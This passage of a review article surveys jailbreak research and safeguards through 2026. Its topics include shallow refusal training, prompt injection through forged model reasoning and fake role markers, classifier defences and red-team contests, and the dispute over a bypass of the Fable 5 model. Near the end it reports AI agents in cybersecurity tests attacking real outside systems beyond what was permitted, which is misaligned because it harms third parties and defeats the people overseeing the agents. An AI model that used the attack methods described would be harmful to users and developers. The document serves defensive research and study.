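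They also tried to deepen the training with 256 examples of replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. After this, supplying the start of a harmful answer worked in only 3% to 5% of cases, and the model lost little of its general ability. Sampling replies under varied settings drew harmful answers to 1% of one set of requests, down from 84%, and to 11% of another, down from 55%. An automated search for text that defeats refusals when appended to a request still succeeded on 19% of one set of requests, down from 66%. Retraining the model on harmful examples could still undo its safety training.

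Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attribute the shallowness to how networks learn. A network learns little from words it already predicts well. Once a reply has begun as a refusal, even a model without safety training finds the rest fairly predictable, so most of the training signal comes from the opening. Their proof assumes the model is nearly certain of the later words, but the probabilities they measured were around 0.5. The proof also covers two simpler training methods, not RLHF. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) makes a similar argument that includes RLHF.

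Lyu and colleagues also object that depth is the wrong goal, because a model tends to continue whatever it has started, and this can lead to harmful output anywhere in a reply. They inserted a short harmful passage partway through a refusal and let the model continue. With a 25-token passage, a Llama-2 model given further ordinary refusal training continued harmfully in 77% of cases. Qi and colleagues' method cut this to 18%. The rate was 4% when the harmful passage came at the start of the reply, where their method had trained the model to recover. Training on interruptions at varied points reduced the rate for mid-refusal passages to 3%, which again shows how closely the protection follows the training examples. The attack requires control over the model's own reply, so it matters more for open models than for chat interfaces.

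Other findings suggest that safety training affects more than the start of a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models partway through harmful replies by inserting the markers that normally introduce the assistant's turn. The internal signs that the model recognised harm became clearer as the reply went on. Pretraining may account for part of this recognition, but the finding means that a model can continue a harmful reply while still representing it as harmful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a common form of preference training suppressed unsafe words between the 20th and 100th tokens, and that presenting the training examples in stages made this suppression 2.7 times as strong.

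*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) also summarises research that traced refusal to small parts of particular models and sometimes switched it off by altering those parts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of this research, warns against concluding that safety as a whole is an added filter or that later training affects only style. "Superficial" therefore fairly describes where refusal training acts most strongly in the models tested, but it does not mean that the training had no deeper effect. Nor is shallowness unavoidable, since modest changes to the training examples reduced it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallowness as the normal condition of safety-trained models and tries to exploit it by training a model to commit to an explicit decision before it replies.

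### Who the model takes to be speaking

Some of the first jailbreaks relied on a false identity, such as Maz's superior model. Chat systems now wrap each part of a conversation in markers that show whether it came from the developer, the user, an outside tool or the model's own reasoning. Users can't write genuine markers, so in principle the model can always distinguish these sources.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) showed in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that, in practice, a model often judges who wrote a text by how it sounds. For each of 313 harmful requests, they had another model write a passage that imitated the target model's private reasoning and concluded that it should answer. They sent the request and the passage together as an ordinary user message. Six OpenAI models, including three versions of GPT-5, had answered at most 4% of such requests when asked plainly or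 with standard jailbreaks. With the forged reasoning, about 60% of the attacks succeeded on average, though the rates for the GPT-5 models were lower, at 17% to 52%.

Absurd justifications, such as one based on the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as well as plausible ones. But when the researchers had a model reword the passages to keep the arguments and remove the typical style of machine reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Rewording would presumably not have weakened a user's persuasive argument this much, so the passages seem to have worked because the models treated them as conclusions they had already reached.

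Ye and colleagues looked for this confusion by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. They used identical web text wrapped in different role markers, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. In a harmless conversation about gardening, the classifiers gave text in the style of reasoning an 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning, even when the markers assigned it to the user. Across 626 jailbreak attempts, the success rate rose from 9% where this confusion was weakest to 90% where it was strongest. The classifiers covered four open models, so the evidence for GPT-5 is only behavioural. Ye and colleagues did not test the ChatGPT of 2022, but if a model judges speakers by their style, someone posing as its superior could easily fool it.

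Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, found that style is only part of the explanation, because models also rely on structure, including fake markers typed as ordinary text. The balance varies by model. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever fooled by misleading content alone but failed on fake markers, while GPT-5.4 was more easily misled by content. When the researchers combined the two in text returned by a tool, Claude Opus 5 followed the planted instructions 30% of the time, about as often as when its real user gave them (29%). The test let the attacker insert any text without filtering, which real tools may not allow. It also measured whether impersonation worked, but a model that mistakes an attacker for its user can still refuse requests it would refuse from the user.

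Edelman and colleagues see this as a failure to generalise. In ordinary training data, the markers, style and layout all point to the same speaker, so a model can learn to rely on any of them and still be right. Which one it relies on matters only when they point to different speakers. The researchers then trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B against each kind of deception in turn. It became very good at resisting new examples of the kind it had trained on, but training on fake markers gave it no protection against misleading content, and training on misleading content gave it none against imitations of Qwen's own markers. Claude v1.3 had shown much the same pattern in 2023, when it rejected role play but answered requests written in base64.

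## Defences and disputes in 2025 and 2026

If training a model against one kind of attack protects it only against that kind, a developer who relies on refusals has to foresee every attack. The leading companies no longer try to do this, and although they still train their models to refuse, they add other safeguards that can catch what the models let through. Anthropic called this "defense in depth" in its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, and said it suspected that no developer could yet make a model resist every jailbreak.

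### Four layers

Safety training now teaches models to reason about rules as well as to produce refusals. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), this helps the model follow the company's written policies and resist attempts to bypass them. The method mainly addresses mismatched generalisation, because a model that works out the purpose of a request may recognise a harmful one in an unfamiliar form. But with the other safeguards switched off, OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.6 model resisted jailbreaks only about as well as its recent predecessors, and the forged reasoning that worked on earlier GPT-5 models exploits this reasoning step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that new training made GPT-6 Astra, released in September, significantly more robust.

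Safety classifiers catch harmful exchanges that the model fails to refuse. A classifier doesn't have to be helpful or stay in character, so it is less affected by the competing objectives that weaken a refusal. It can also stop a reply partway through. OpenAI's Moderation API was a simple classifier of this kind in 2022, and some newer ones also monitor the model's internal activity.

A security consultant and a thief may ask for the same attack code in the same words, so the text of the request can't be used to tell them apart. Companies therefore use access controls to reserve some abilities for customers they have checked. In June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, was for a small group of trusted organisations defending software, and Fable 5, with stronger safeguards, was for everyone else.

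Developers monitor for attacks that have already succeeded, and for requests that seem harmless individually but are dangerous in combination. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days for this purpose. OpenAI scans for patterns across conversations, and it trained Astra to refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as high risk. Monitoring cannot undo an answer already given, but it can prevent someone from continuing to use the same jailbreak for weeks.

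### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of the classifier layer. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to permit and what to block. For example, it permits explanations of school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without harmlessness training wrote prompts and replies in each category. The researchers varied these by translating and paraphrasing them and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, then trained two classifiers on the results.

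One classifier checks the prompt, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it. At every token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and it stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. The protection therefore lasts for the whole reply, unlike refusal training that acts mostly on the first few words.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with a single method. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the same research, reports that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run.

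An improved version was tested against 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against the Claude model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Computing costs rose by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested a different system from the one with these modest increases.

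In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a model guarded by classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The defence held for five days, but by the end of the week four entrants had got through all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge in total. The successful approaches included role play and ciphers, which were familiar from ChatGPT's early days. The contest was easier than a real attack in two respects, since an automatic grader told entrants when an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers.

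In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) traced some of the remaining failures to checking prompts and replies separately. A disguised reply can look harmless to a classifier without access to the prompt. They therefore used one classifier to assess each reply together with its prompt, which worked better but took more compute.

To reduce computation, they added a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity. It checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a larger classifier. The probe also partly meets Wei and colleagues' call for safeguards as capable as the model, because it uses the model's own representation of each exchange.

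| System | High-risk attacks found | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100% |
| Prompt and reply judged together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

An attack counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. An estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the last system produced no universal jailbreak.

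The new design clearly saves a lot of computation. It adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run a model, compared with about 24% for the earlier design, if that figure still holds. The gain in robustness is less certain. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have included three or four successful high-risk attacks, but if attempts were independent, there would still be about a one in nine chance of seeing one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the earlier design refused only 0.073% in their own comparison, so most of that improvement did not come from the final design.

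Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable. Two that got past the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The difference suggests that better methods would reduce capability less.

### How long a universal jailbreak takes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks AI companies' safeguards with the companies' cooperation and measures how long its experts need to break them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system, using a publicly known weakness. The second took them more than seven hours because they had to develop a new attack. They had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested.

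Some recent systems still fell to basic jailbreaks, and attackers often found it much easier to get answers on topics other than biology. More capable models were hardly more resistant to attack, and capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort a company puts into its defences. Models whose weights anyone can download remain especially hard to protect, because users can easily remove the refusals and switch off the classifiers.

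Later results do not show a steady rise in the effort required. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to build a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The security company Penligent writes that, according to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, AISI developed universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, and AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

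These times show that a skilled team can still break a leading system within a working day in at least some areas. They are not directly comparable with the seven hours for biology, or with Anthropic's totals, which add up the work of many people of varying skill. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Attackers who adapt to a defence have therefore kept succeeding, although the strongest defences now take far more work to break than ChatGPT's did in 2022.

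### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The company, the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon then got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June. The next day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with the administration that the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with Anthropic said officials gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

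At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an export control order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model in wide public use.

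The government based its case on Anthropic's response as well as the jailbreak. White House adviser David Sacks said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, quotes Sacks as accusing Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Albergotti also reports, citing one unnamed source, that officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this with the company.

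According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials gave a much more alarming account of the bypass. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything and said officials had given it no details in their first call.

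Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advises the Commerce Department, had read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that researchers gave the model code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it, and the researchers then took several manual steps to produce scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris called this ordinary defensive work and said that blocking it would make the model worse at defence.

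Her account differs from the officials' mainly in how much the bypass unlocked. But Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses. About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed a letter calling for the controls to end. They argued that other models, some of them Chinese, could do similar reviews.

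Test results in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) support this argument. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that Anthropic tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. This evidence comes from an interested party, and so, indirectly, does Moussouris's review, although she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). The evidence is still more specific than anything officials offered in public for the claim that the bypass had opened the model's full abilities. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic refused to cooperate, because the two sides contradict each other.

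The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. This weakens Moussouris's claim that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour. But Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, a drawback she had predicted.

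### The safety margin

When Anthropic launched Fable, it had already accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless requests. Any classifier will block some harmless requests and miss some dangerous ones, and its developer must choose how suspicious a request has to look before the classifier blocks it. Anthropic deliberately sets this threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous one has to look very clearly safe to get through. It calls these probably harmless requests the safety margin, and made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

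The margin also means that someone who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only material that Anthropic blocked as a precaution. Anthropic says the Amazon technique did no more than this.

In a later post on Fable's safeguards, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups. The classifiers are meant to block "prohibited" uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", which includes developing exploits and authorised break-in tests. They allow many "low-risk dual use" requests, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, but block a large fraction. They are also meant to allow "benign" work such as debugging, but they block some of it.

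Protection against attackers therefore also restricts legitimate users. A professional hired to test a hospital's network cannot use Fable for much of the job. When Fable's classifier blocks a programmer's request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the programmer still gets help, but of lower quality. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6, whose cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI also lets users retry on a weaker model.

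The refusal rates for Constitutional Classifiers are a poor guide to how often cybersecurity safeguards block legitimate requests. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to purify a nerve agent, but millions ask for help with faulty code, and bugs are often also security holes.

### Grading a jailbreak

The Fable dispute was partly about how serious a bypass must be before a company or a government acts. Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with its industry partners, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

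The scale adds up scores on four measures. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have. Breadth is the number of different attacks or targets it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak rates CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it.

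Anthropic illustrates the first measure with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as severe. The same finding today would rate zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the attacker would gain nothing.

By this reasoning, the Amazon technique would probably rate at or near zero, since weaker models matched its results, which is convenient for the company that drafted the scale. The choice of baseline is also a problem, because once several companies' models can help with an attack, jailbreaking any one of them adds little, even if the models together have made the attack much easier than it was a year earlier.

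The scale covers only cybersecurity, so it does not apply to most of the jailbreaks of December 2022. Under the same reasoning, they would score high on three of the four measures, because they worked on many subjects, needed little skill and quickly became public. But anyone could find hotwiring instructions with a search engine, so the capability gain was about zero, and the overall rating would also be about zero. An equally simple trick that worked on a model with expert hacking skills could rate as critical.

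The scale measures danger, so a low rating doesn't indicate how badly the safety training failed. The scale would also miss harms that depend on volume, such as mass-produced hate speech.

### Attacks without a jailbreak

The dispute over misuse and misalignment returned in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside systems without being jailbroken. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

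Anthropic's Claude models also broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. AISI has disclosed another case, from its own testing, in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Better jailbreak resistance would have done little to prevent these attacks, because the testers had asked for hacking and the agents went on to attack targets outside the permitted set. A model that refused all hacking would have avoided the problem, but it could not have taken the test and would be of little use to defenders. Isolating the agents reliably and monitoring them closely would have addressed the failure more directly.

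OpenAI now treats misuse and misaligned behaviour as separate problems. When it released Astra, it added monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever outside customers let the model use tools, alongside its safeguards against misuse. OpenAI reports that Astra respects security boundaries better than its predecessor. But in simulations that AISI described the same month, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models, even though it was harder to jailbreak.
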